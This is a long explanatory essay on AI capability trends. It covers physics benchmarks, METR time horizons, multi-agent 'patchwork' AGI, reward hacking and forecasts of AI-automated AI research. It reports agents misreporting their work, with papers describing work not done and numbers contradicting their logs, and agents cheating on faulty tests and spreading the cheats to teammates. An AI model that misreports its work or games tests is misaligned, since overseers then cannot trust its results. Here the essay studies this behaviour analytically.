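Physics allows a closer comparison, because researchers have tested the same models on calculations and on whole projects. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Every answer had a form that software could check, such as a number that nobody could easily guess. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of under $3. Without web access it still solved 46, apparently because it had memorised much of the literature.

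At first Astra seemed to have failed several more problems, but the experts then found mistakes in their own solutions, and Astra's answers matched the corrected ones. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also reports faulty grading in leading physics benchmarks. These errors complicate the division between verifiable and open-ended work, because grading against an answer key is only as reliable as the key. If the key is wrong, a model in training would lose reward for a correct answer.

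FrontierPhysics gives agents tasks that are much closer to a research project. The 56 tasks come from projects that 42 physicists carried out themselves. The agent gets the sort of instructions a professor might give at the start of a project, and has to choose a method, produce numerical results and write a paper. The best agent, based on Claude Opus 5.5, passed 46 of 168 attempts, or 27%. Astra, which was nearly perfect at the calculations, passed 23%.

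That contrast looks like Kapoor's chasm, but the tasks differ in more than whether their answers can be checked. The original projects took about 270 days on average, far longer than the calculations. Astra also got the numerical results right in only 39% of its attempts, even though software could check that part. With Opus, 46% of attempts had the right numbers, but about two-fifths of those failed because the paper missed something essential.

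The physicists who examined Astra's work found careless reasoning in 48% of the failed attempts and poor intuition about what mattered in 34%. They seldom blamed a lack of knowledge. A typical error was to test a result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption, so the test could not reveal the mistake.

Telling agents the criterion doesn't solve the problem either. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, to suggest follow-ups to 15 of their papers and specify what a successful follow-up would have to establish. Nine agents received all these conditions and wrote 135 papers, none of which met every condition. That was a strict standard, but 114 of the papers failed on honesty, most often because they described work the agents had not done or gave numbers that contradicted the agents' records.

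Developers could probably train away much of this misreporting, because software can compare the numbers in a paper with the logs, which makes honest reporting at least partly verifiable. Models already differ widely in how honestly they report. Astra passed the honesty check on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents never passed it.

It will be harder to design a reward for choosing what to work on. Chandra and colleagues have noticed that agents asked for new problems dwell on details a physicist would find dull, and that agents are bad at switching to a simpler question when the first proves too hard. They say they can't quantify this and that other physicists may have had different experiences. They also say physicists are far from agreeing on which problems are interesting. A model trained on physicists' preferences to judge problems would reflect that disagreement, and it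 might take decades to learn whose taste was right.

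## Turning models into agents that carry out long tasks

The agents that attempted those physics projects were language models connected to other software. On its own, a language model takes in text and produces more text, but it cannot open a file or run a program. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold, a program that carries out the model's commands and feeds the results back to it.

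Suppose a company asks an agent to find out why its website shows the wrong dates. The scaffold sends the model the request and a list of commands it can use. The model writes a brief plan, then a command to search the code for anything that handles dates. The scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the text, which the model uses to choose its next command. It might change a line, run the site's tests, and try a different change if any fail. The loop continues until the model reports that it has finished or reaches a limit on time or text.

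That growing text is the agent's working memory, and a model can take in only a limited amount at once. For longer jobs, the scaffold can let the model save notes in files and look them up later. It can also let the model start helper agents. A helper might read fifty files and send back one paragraph, so the main agent doesn't have to read the files itself.

Writers on AI risk treat agents as the step from a system with a lot of knowledge to one that can do a job. A chatbot may be able to explain how to repair a website, but a person has to make the changes, notice what went wrong and ask another question. Many jobs consist largely of such steps, and the right next step often depends on how the last one turned out. An agent can also do harm without anyone acting on its advice, and Cotra's story about Alex, a model that controls a keyboard and mouse, depends on this.

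The loop works with an ordinary language model. The difficulty is getting through many steps in a row without going badly wrong.

### Timing tasks on people

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR proposed measuring an agent's ability to carry out long tasks by its time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

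According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organization first pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates. The agent then tries each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.

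METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with task length on a logarithmic scale. One way to write the curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^k)

According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning it succeeded about half the time on tasks of that length, and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These figures imply a value of about 0.8 for k, which sets how steeply the success curve falls as tasks get longer. The curve then gives GPT-5 a 27% chance of success on an eight-hour task.

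The hours describe how hard a task is for a person, not how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The parts of a long task must also depend on one another. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair uncovers a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

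### From two hours to a working week

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. OpenAI's o3 had reached about 110 minutes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentions that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that would take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. With the larger collection, the long-run doubling time for models' horizons was 196 days, close to the original figure, but for the models of 2024 and 2025 it was three to four months.

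Models' time horizons soon exceeded what the test could measure reliably. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the researchers. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the interval is so wide because there are few very long tasks, the times humans need for them are more often guesses, and the model was close to the top of the scale. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

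METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and used much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. In January, Cotra had expected the best horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. A working week is about 40 hours, so progress was near the top of Cotra's range, although the tasks had changed since then.

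A working year of 2,000 hours is 50 times as long as a working week. If the trend continued, horizons would reach a working year in about 20 months at the recent pace, or in a little over three years at the original pace. Forecasters have relied heavily on such calculations. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

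The growth rate is more robust than the horizons themselves. METR treats the time people take to complete tasks as exact. When ErnestScribbler (2026) dropped that assumption in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But people differ widely in how fast they work, and a consistent error as large as those differences would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Accounting for people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

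Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that it does. He found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This could have exaggerated the speed-up of 2024, when leading models passed through part of the 2-to-30-minute range, but it can't explain the later growth from two hours to a working week.

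### What the horizon leaves out

METR warns against reading an eight-hour horizon as the ability to do a day's work in any job. The people timed on the tasks started each one without prior context, so models should be compared with a new hire or a freelance contractor. An employee who knows the project would be much faster because they have learned on the job, which present models mostly cannot do.

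Nearly all the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. When METR looked at other domains, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs, it found similar exponential trends but different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model that can complete programming tasks lasting a working week might be limited to tasks lasting minutes in another field.

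The original tasks were also unusually tidy, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result. METR's *Notes* describe a similar finding from March 2026 about SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real problems in open-source software. Project maintainers would have refused to merge about half of the recent agents' code changes that passed the benchmark's tests. METR concludes that test scores can overstate how useful agents are without human feedback or a better set-up. That qualification matters because a new programmer's first attempt often comes back with comments too.

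The open-ended tasks in the November update show the same weakness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On the design task, METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. That is progress, but there are too few such tasks to tell how fast models are improving.

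### How reliability falls with length

A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs, at least when the work is hard to check. METR also publishes an 80% horizon but not a 99% one, because measuring that would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the estimate.

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a way to calculate it in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). A task consists of steps, any of which can end the attempt, and longer tasks have more of them. If each minute of human working time carries the same risk of failure, success falls in the way that a radioactive substance decays:

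P = 2^(−t/T)

An agent with a 50% horizon of 5 hours then has a 25% chance on a 10-hour task and 12.5% on a 15-hour one. Turning the formula round gives the horizon for any success rate:

t = T × log₂(1/P)

80%: 5 hours × 0.322 ≈ 1.6 hours

99%: 5 hours × 0.0145 ≈ 4 minutes

On this model, an agent that completes half of five-hour tasks needs about six more doublings before it completes 99% of them. That would take three and a half years at the original pace and almost two at the recent one.

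The formula fitted the first data well but somewhat overestimated reliability. It puts the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon, whereas Kwa and colleagues found it was between a sixth and a quarter. For GPT-5, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR measured 25.

Ord has since changed his mind. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes him as concluding that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate", because the risk of failure declines as the task goes on. Later analyses add an exponent, κ, to the formula:

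P = 2^(−(t/T)^κ)

With κ = 1, this is Ord's original model. With a smaller κ, the risk per minute is high at first and then drops. One analysis found κ values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. GPT-5's two horizons give a κ of 0.67. The table compares three curves with the same 50% horizon of 5 hours.

| Length of task | Constant risk (κ = 1) | Typical leading model (κ = 0.7) | People (κ = 0.37) |
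|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 87% | 80% | 68% |
| 5 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 hours | 6% | 16% | 31% |
| 40 hours | 0.4% | 5% | 22% |

The constant-risk model overestimates the chance of success on short tasks and underestimates it on long ones. With κ = 0.7, the 99% horizon is about 43 seconds instead of 4 minutes, but success on a 40-hour task is no longer almost impossible.

*Within-task hazards* points out that a falling risk of failure can't establish that agents catch and repair their own mistakes as they go, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 1 hour and the other half have one of 10 hours, with constant risk in each group. About 28% of attempts fail in the first hour. By the eleventh hour, almost all the surviving attempts are on the easier tasks. Only 7% of those attempts fail in that hour, so the risk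 has dropped by three-quarters even though no agent has corrected a mistake.

METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that such differences between tasks are large. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and was inconsistent on the rest. If failures were random slips, running the agent several times and checking the results would remove most of them. But repeated runs don't help with tasks that the agent always fails, which need a better model or scaffold.

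A similar question applies to the most pointed criticism of METR's chart, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares the chart with data from OpenAI and Google on the work their own staff give to agents. By Faisal's account, the horizons at an 80% success rate are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. According to Naam, estimates derived from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, and the gap is widening.

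Part of that gap could come from tasks that models fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as an unclear request or a missing file. If 15% of tasks were impossible in this way and the rest followed Ord's formula with a half-life of 5 hours, the 80% horizon would shrink from 97 minutes to 26. If 20% were impossible, the success rate would be below 80% for tasks of any length. Naam discusses impossible tasks among the objections to the analysis, along with doubts about the capability index used to convert models' scores into horizons. These objections make the ratios less reliable than they look. But an employee can ask what an unclear request means, so an agent that fails there has still failed at part of the job. Epoch AI's test on its own office work, which Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), suggests the same.

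The trend in METR's time horizons is good evidence that agents are quickly getting better at long, well-specified software tasks, but much weaker evidence of when they could take over a whole job.

### General intelligence from a group

Some writers think no single agent needs to handle every task. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a report on what he called Comprehensive AI Services. He expected superintelligent abilities to come from many AI services, each with a limited task, more than from one all-purpose agent. One service might translate, another might design circuits, and others would develop new services as needed. The collection as a whole would be general because it could keep extending itself to new tasks.

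Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind define AGI in *Distributional AGI Safety* as a system that can do any task that people can routinely do. They argue that it may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of that standard. In their example, several agents produce a financial report together. An orchestrator, meaning an agent that hands out work, assigns one agent to find news and company filings, a second to extract the figures, and a third to write and run code that analyses them. The orchestrator then combines the results into a report that none of the agents could have produced alone.

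These writers expect economic incentives to encourage the development of agents. The best model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses pick cheaper ones that are good enough, and developers build specialised agents to serve them. Agents can also exchange information much faster than human staff, and one coordinator can deal with every agent directly instead of through layers of managers.

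A patchwork of agents would need several things before it could amount to AGI. The agents need complementary skills, which can come from different tools and scaffolds as well as different models. They need a common way to find and talk to one another, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools and data. Each task has to reach a suitable agent, though Tomašev and colleagues think this might happen without a central orchestrator if agents can find, or buy, each other's services. Agents also have to be cheap and easy enough to use that many businesses connect them, because a sparse network would have little general ability.

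If those conditions came about gradually, AGI might too. A better orchestrator could also produce it suddenly from agents that already existed. Tomašev and colleagues worry that nobody would notice, since developers test models individually. They suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across many fields. They also allow for a weaker kind of patchwork in which agents set the goals and hire people for narrow or physical tasks.

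The financial report example is less impressive than it seems, because its agents lack tools more than intelligence. One good model with a search engine, a document reader and a programming environment could do all four parts. A group does help when a job is too large for one agent's working memory or when its parts can run at the same time, but it is harder to see how a group could supply an ability that every member lacks. If no agent can tell a promising research question from a dull one, an orchestrator has no agent to give that task to. Splitting the task into smaller questions might help, but someone has to show that this kind of judgement can be divided into parts that agents can handle.

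Single agents have also improved a great deal since December 2025, when Tomašev and colleagues wrote in their paper that most models had time horizons of less than three hours. Longer horizons weaken one reason for needing a group of agents, but they also make each agent in a group more useful, so they don't show whether AGI would first come from a single agent or a group.

### Errors and cheating in groups

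Another doubt about the patchwork is that agents pass on their mistakes. If five agents each do their part of a report correctly 90% of the time, and any bad part spoils the result, only 59% of the reports will be sound. A reviewer that caught 80% of the bad parts and sent each back for one more try would raise the figure to 87%. This assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the workers', which is doubtful when they are all copies of one model. Astra's checks on its own physics results had the same weakness.

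Agents can also learn to cheat from each other. Sumer Vaid tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026). The agents got programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. They could report the fault, submit correct code and fail that test, or cheat by writing code to pass it, which the instructions forbade.

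Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file that listed each teammate's earlier code and whether it had been accepted. In the first round, 33% cheated, even though the file was still empty and they had nobody to copy. The increase came from a sentence in the team's instructions, where Vaid wrote that code passing the visible tests is accepted, and had little to do with being in a team. When single agents got the same sentence and an empty file, 30 of 68 cheated.

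The later spread of cheating did depend on other agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Marking the cheat as rejected did little to prevent this, and agents went on to cheat on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

These rates would probably be lower in ordinary work, since every problem in the experiment offered an easy way to cheat. They still give reason to doubt that a large group will correct its members' faults by itself. In a chain like the one that produced the financial report, the next agent would treat the bad code as finished work and build on it.

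The results are weaker evidence that a patchwork AGI is impossible. A group can be both very capable and dishonest, a combination that risk writers already fear. A single sentence also affected how often agents cheated, which suggests that developers have some control over it. Keeping agents from seeing each other's work would stop cheats from spreading through a shared file, but it would also keep agents from learning a teammate's better solution, which is much of the reason for having a team.

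## Using AI to speed up AI research

Most AI research is work on a computer, so agents that can carry out long software tasks can do some of it. If they help build better models, those models can be used as better agents, which can help with the next round of research. Writers who expect AGI within a few years often put more weight on this loop than on any other part of the route to AGI.

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

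Good's argument starts from a machine that is already well past AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky moved the starting point earlier. From 2001 he wrote about a "seed AI", a program that need not be as clever as a person at first but can understand and improve its own design. He called this process recursive self-improvement, and in 2008 he compared it to the first nuclear reactor, where the chain reaction grew because each neutron released slightly more than one new neutron on average, and would have died out if that average had been slightly below one.

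In 2016 Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum mapped the scenario as a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to trace how combinations of events could cause an accident. In their tree, somebody builds a seed AI, it improves itself into a superintelligence, and people fail to contain it or to make its goals safe. Barrett and Baum wanted to find places where people could intervene, and didn't try to explain how anyone would build the seed AI.

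In the current version of the argument, many copies of a model do the ordinary work of an AI company, such as writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next. No program has to rewrite itself. Developers only need to automate AI research, and the models then find the remaining steps to artificial general intelligence.

This explanation leaves automated AI researchers to work out how to reach artificial general intelligence. Someone who asks how models will come to learn on the job, for example, is told only that these researchers are supposed to work on the problem. That answer has some value, since funders often back good research teams without knowing what they will discover. But funders can look at a team's record, and automated AI researchers hardly have one yet.

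### The AI Futures Model

The most detailed public account of AI speeding up AI research comes from the AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, a fictional company's agents surpass its best programmers in March 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. The project's AI Futures Model, from the end of 2025, simulates this process in three stages.

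In the first stage, AI takes over coding. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this stage as ending with the "automated coder", when a company building AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. People still choose the experiments, but AI can set them up quickly, so the company can run as many as its chips allow.

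In the second stage, AI takes over research "taste", the ability to pick promising experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Better taste gets more progress out of the same chips. Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, estimates that a top researcher's taste is worth about four times a median researcher's. A company could copy an AI with top-level taste and use it on every project.

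In the third stage, AI systems that are better at AI research than the best people build their own successors, until one reaches superintelligence. Along the way they reach AGI, which the group defines as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. So in this model, AI takes over AI research before it reaches AGI.

The group used to date the automated coder mainly from METR's time horizons, but nobody knew what horizon such a system would need. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate from three years to one, at an 80% success rate, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In August the forecasters began to give more weight to uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they track uplift minus one and assume that it grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were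 an uplift of 2 at present, a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder:

growth needed: (20 − 1) / (2 − 1) = 19-fold

doublings: log₂(19) ≈ 4.25

time: 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

All three inputs involve a lot of guesswork. The present uplift of 2 is a compromise between a survey of Anthropic's staff, whose answers averaged 4, and a METR experiment that found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR considers its result too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Some independent evidence supports a figure around 2. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI, and METR's Thomas Kwa argues that, on standard economic assumptions, this implies an uplift above 2.

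The doubling time comes from Anthropic's surveys too. Staff estimates of uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because Anthropic's newest model was ahead of the company's usual trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

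Changing one input at a time shows how much each matters.

| Assumption | Doublings needed | Months to automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.2 | 21 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 |
| Automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | 5.0 | 25 |
| Present uplift is only 1.1 | 7.6 | 38 |

Even the slowest of these arrives in 2029, so the forecast depends more on the assumption that growth continues. If people still had to do 5% of the coding at their old speed, uplift could never exceed a factor of 20, however fast AI did the rest. The full model assumes that AI will eventually do every coding task better than people, so this limit doesn't apply.

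There is less data to extrapolate from for research judgement. The group raised its estimate of how fast this ability improves after it saw unpublished tests in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts, but only on verifiable tasks. An automated researcher also needs judgement on open-ended projects, where agents have done poorly so far.

### How the forecasts moved

When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, and Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder, was 2030. By the end of 2025 the group had pushed its forecasts back. Kokotajlo expected even the automated coder only in late 2029, and Lifland expected it in early 2032. In April 2026 they moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030, because METR's trend was steeper than they had thought and new models matched it. The August update brought the forecasts slightly closer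 again, leaving Kokotajlo's median for AGI less than two and a half years away.

A shift of a year and a half within about three months suggests the medians are very sensitive to the latest evidence. Other forecasters got different answers from similar material. In February 2026, METR's Kwa published a simplified, eight-parameter version of the AI Futures Model. This version predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development around 2032.

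The group also compares actual progress with its scenario. In August it estimated that progress was moving at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, but measured uplift, the indicator that matters most to the loop, had fallen much further behind than the others. This was partly because the group had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. Naam makes a harsher comparison, saying that the tasks agents complete with 80% reliability in *AI 2027* are more than 100 times as long as those agents handle inside OpenAI and Google. The doubts about Naam's comparison with METR's chart apply here too.

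### When the loop sustains itself

An automated research staff would not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion, because improvements might get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out the condition for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in the human workforce, chips or other outside inputs.

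Their method uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. The loop has three links, each with its own elasticity, and the product of the three is the strength of the whole loop. If the product is above 1, each gain leads to a larger proportional gain in the next cycle. If it is below 1, the gains shrink and the acceleration dies out.

- Research effort improves algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so has the effort that goes into it, counting both people and chips. The elasticity is therefore about 1. It already allows for ideas getting harder to find.
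- Better algorithms make models more capable. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to Epoch AI's capability index, which gives an elasticity of 6.5 on the scale that Cunningham and colleagues use.
- More capable models add to research effort. Nobody has measured this link properly, so they calculate how strong it would have to be:

1 × 6.5 × x > 1, so x > 0.15

Each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

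To see whether this is happening, Cunningham and colleagues go back to February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent and there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers at all. The index has since risen by 16 points, and Anthropic's staff have reported a fourfold uplift:

ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.087

That is about 9% per point, which makes the strength of the loop 6.5 × 0.087, or about 0.56, well short of 1. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker still. They conclude that feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but appears to be strengthening.

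The average does not show how quickly the effect may be strengthening. In the surveys behind Kokotajlo's estimate, uplift grew 3.2-fold in seven months. If the index rose at its usual 14 points a year, it gained about 8 points in that time, so uplift grew 14% per point, just below the threshold. However, these are the same doubtful surveys, and they cover engineers' speed, which is only part of research effort.

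The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year when every stage of training is counted. On that estimate, if research effort still triples each year, the threshold would drop to about 7% a point, and the loop would already have passed it. But OpenAI says the share of its research computing that runs coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort achieves less than the calculation assumes, and the threshold is higher. A reasonable best guess is that the loop has not yet passed the threshold, but this could easily be wrong.

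Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar condition using a quantity that resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic. It compares how much a gain in ability helps later research with how much harder the next gain has become. Buying more chips can speed up progress without changing this number, so fast progress, such as the recent drop in OpenAI's pretraining loss, doesn't by itself show that the self-improvement loop sustains itself. A loop that has just become self-amplifying may also be too slow to notice at first.

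The time it takes to train a successor also limits the speed of progress. If new models arrive every six months and the reproduction number is 1.2, an initial gain can't grow by more than about 20% every six months, however many AI researchers are at work.

Burtsev adds that companies can be above the threshold together even if each is below it alone. If each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own work and gets another 0.4 from the other's publications, tools and former employees, the combined number is 1.1. An estimate for Anthropic alone, like the one above, could therefore miss a loop that runs through the whole industry.

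### Better at research, or better at everything

Using AI to develop AGI would be circular if only AGI could do AI research well. The AI Futures Model avoids this by assuming that AI research requires a smaller set of skills than AGI does. That assumption creates a different difficulty, which Cunningham and colleagues describe by distinguishing "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" capabilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy.

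A feedback loop in AI research requires only narrow improvement. An AI could get better at finding faster training methods, and those methods could make it better still at the same work, while it stayed mediocre at running a company or caring for patients. Some fields may lack suitable training data, which more efficient training would not supply. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, and expect it to favour easily checked work such as software and mathematics.

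Even a narrow acceleration might be brief. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million, and further work on the cheaper process could save at most another $500,000. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. If a piece of code uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, it can be made at most twice as fast.

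A narrow acceleration could still lead to AGI if the improved AI researchers found the missing general methods. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that pursues benchmark scores and happens to find a way for models to learn on the job from very little experience. The delegated answer depends heavily on this possibility, which connects progress on measurable problems with abilities that nobody knows how to measure, but it is also the part of the answer with the least evidence.

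### What OpenAI has measured

AI companies have begun to publish data on how much research their agents do. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

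Before June 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for less total time than its people worked. By mid-August they were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) puts the October figure at 5.7 agent-workdays a day per researcher, after an elevenfold increase. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and those at the 90th percentile used $23,000, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

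An agent can spend a whole night on a useless experiment, so five agent-workdays are not equivalent to five extra researchers. Success rates are more informative than counts of agent-workdays. The November report estimates how often agents finished a task without human help, grouped by how long the task would have taken a person.

| Human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
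| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so some of the improvement could come from people learning what agents do well. This doesn't matter much for the company's output, but it means forecasters can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better models.

People also often intervene in the agents' work. In the September data, over half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour group had needed at least one human intervention in the previous six months. Only a tiny share of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Interviewees in the November study criticised the agents' research judgement and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence"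 of staying ahead of the agents in ideas.

These reports fit the first stage of the AI Futures Model quite well, with a few early signs of the second. They don't show how much research as a whole has sped up. OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August than in any month since its records began in January 2025, but the company had also acquired many more chips. OpenAI points out that as agents take over some tasks, the ones they can't do will take up more of the researchers' time and slow down the rest of the work.

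Benchmarks cannot replace such data. METR (2026) notes that most tests of AI research skill have no human scores for comparison, or only scores for people who worked for 8 or 40 hours. It adds that agents might do well on textbook problems without being able to improve a company's highly optimised algorithms.

METR has tried to measure the overall effect at Anthropic. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic's scores on clearly defined tasks were improving 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up. This is probably the best outside evidence that the loop already matters. But it wasn't a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. The result also covers only clearly defined tasks, where Cunningham and colleagues would expect a narrow acceleration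 to show up.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad gives the most systematic case against an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). The singularity hypothesis is that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that the hypothesis requires a kind of growth that scientists should find implausible, and that its defenders have not provided the evidence such a strong claim needs.

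One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. Keeping the number of transistors on a chip doubling at a steady rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If AI research follows the same pattern, a machine that is twice as good at research may need more than twice the effort to produce its next improvement.

Defenders of the explosion argument can accept all of this, because the number of AI researchers isn't fixed. A better algorithm lets a company run more copies of a better model on the same chips, and an explosion follows if this extra research effort grows faster than the difficulty of making further progress. Cunningham and colleagues include Thorstad's point in the first link of their loop. This reply shows only that an explosion is possible, and Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of the loop's current strength supports Thorstad's view.

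Thorstad also argues that growth runs into bottlenecks, because a process cannot go faster than its slowest essential part. If AI did 90% of research instantly and the other 10% went at the old speed, research would go only ten times as fast. A defender can answer that a tenfold speedup would already be extraordinary, and that AI would take over some of the remaining tasks too. The second answer assumes that AI can learn those tasks, which a sceptic has no reason to grant.

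Thorstad is also concerned about physical limits, since transistors can't shrink much below a few atoms and computers need energy and cooling. Writers who expect a software explosion reply that it could run on existing chips, and that the limits may be a long way off. Burtsev's model supports a middle position, in which the loop can amplify itself for a time and then die down as one approach to AI runs out of improvements, though it can still have large effects before then.

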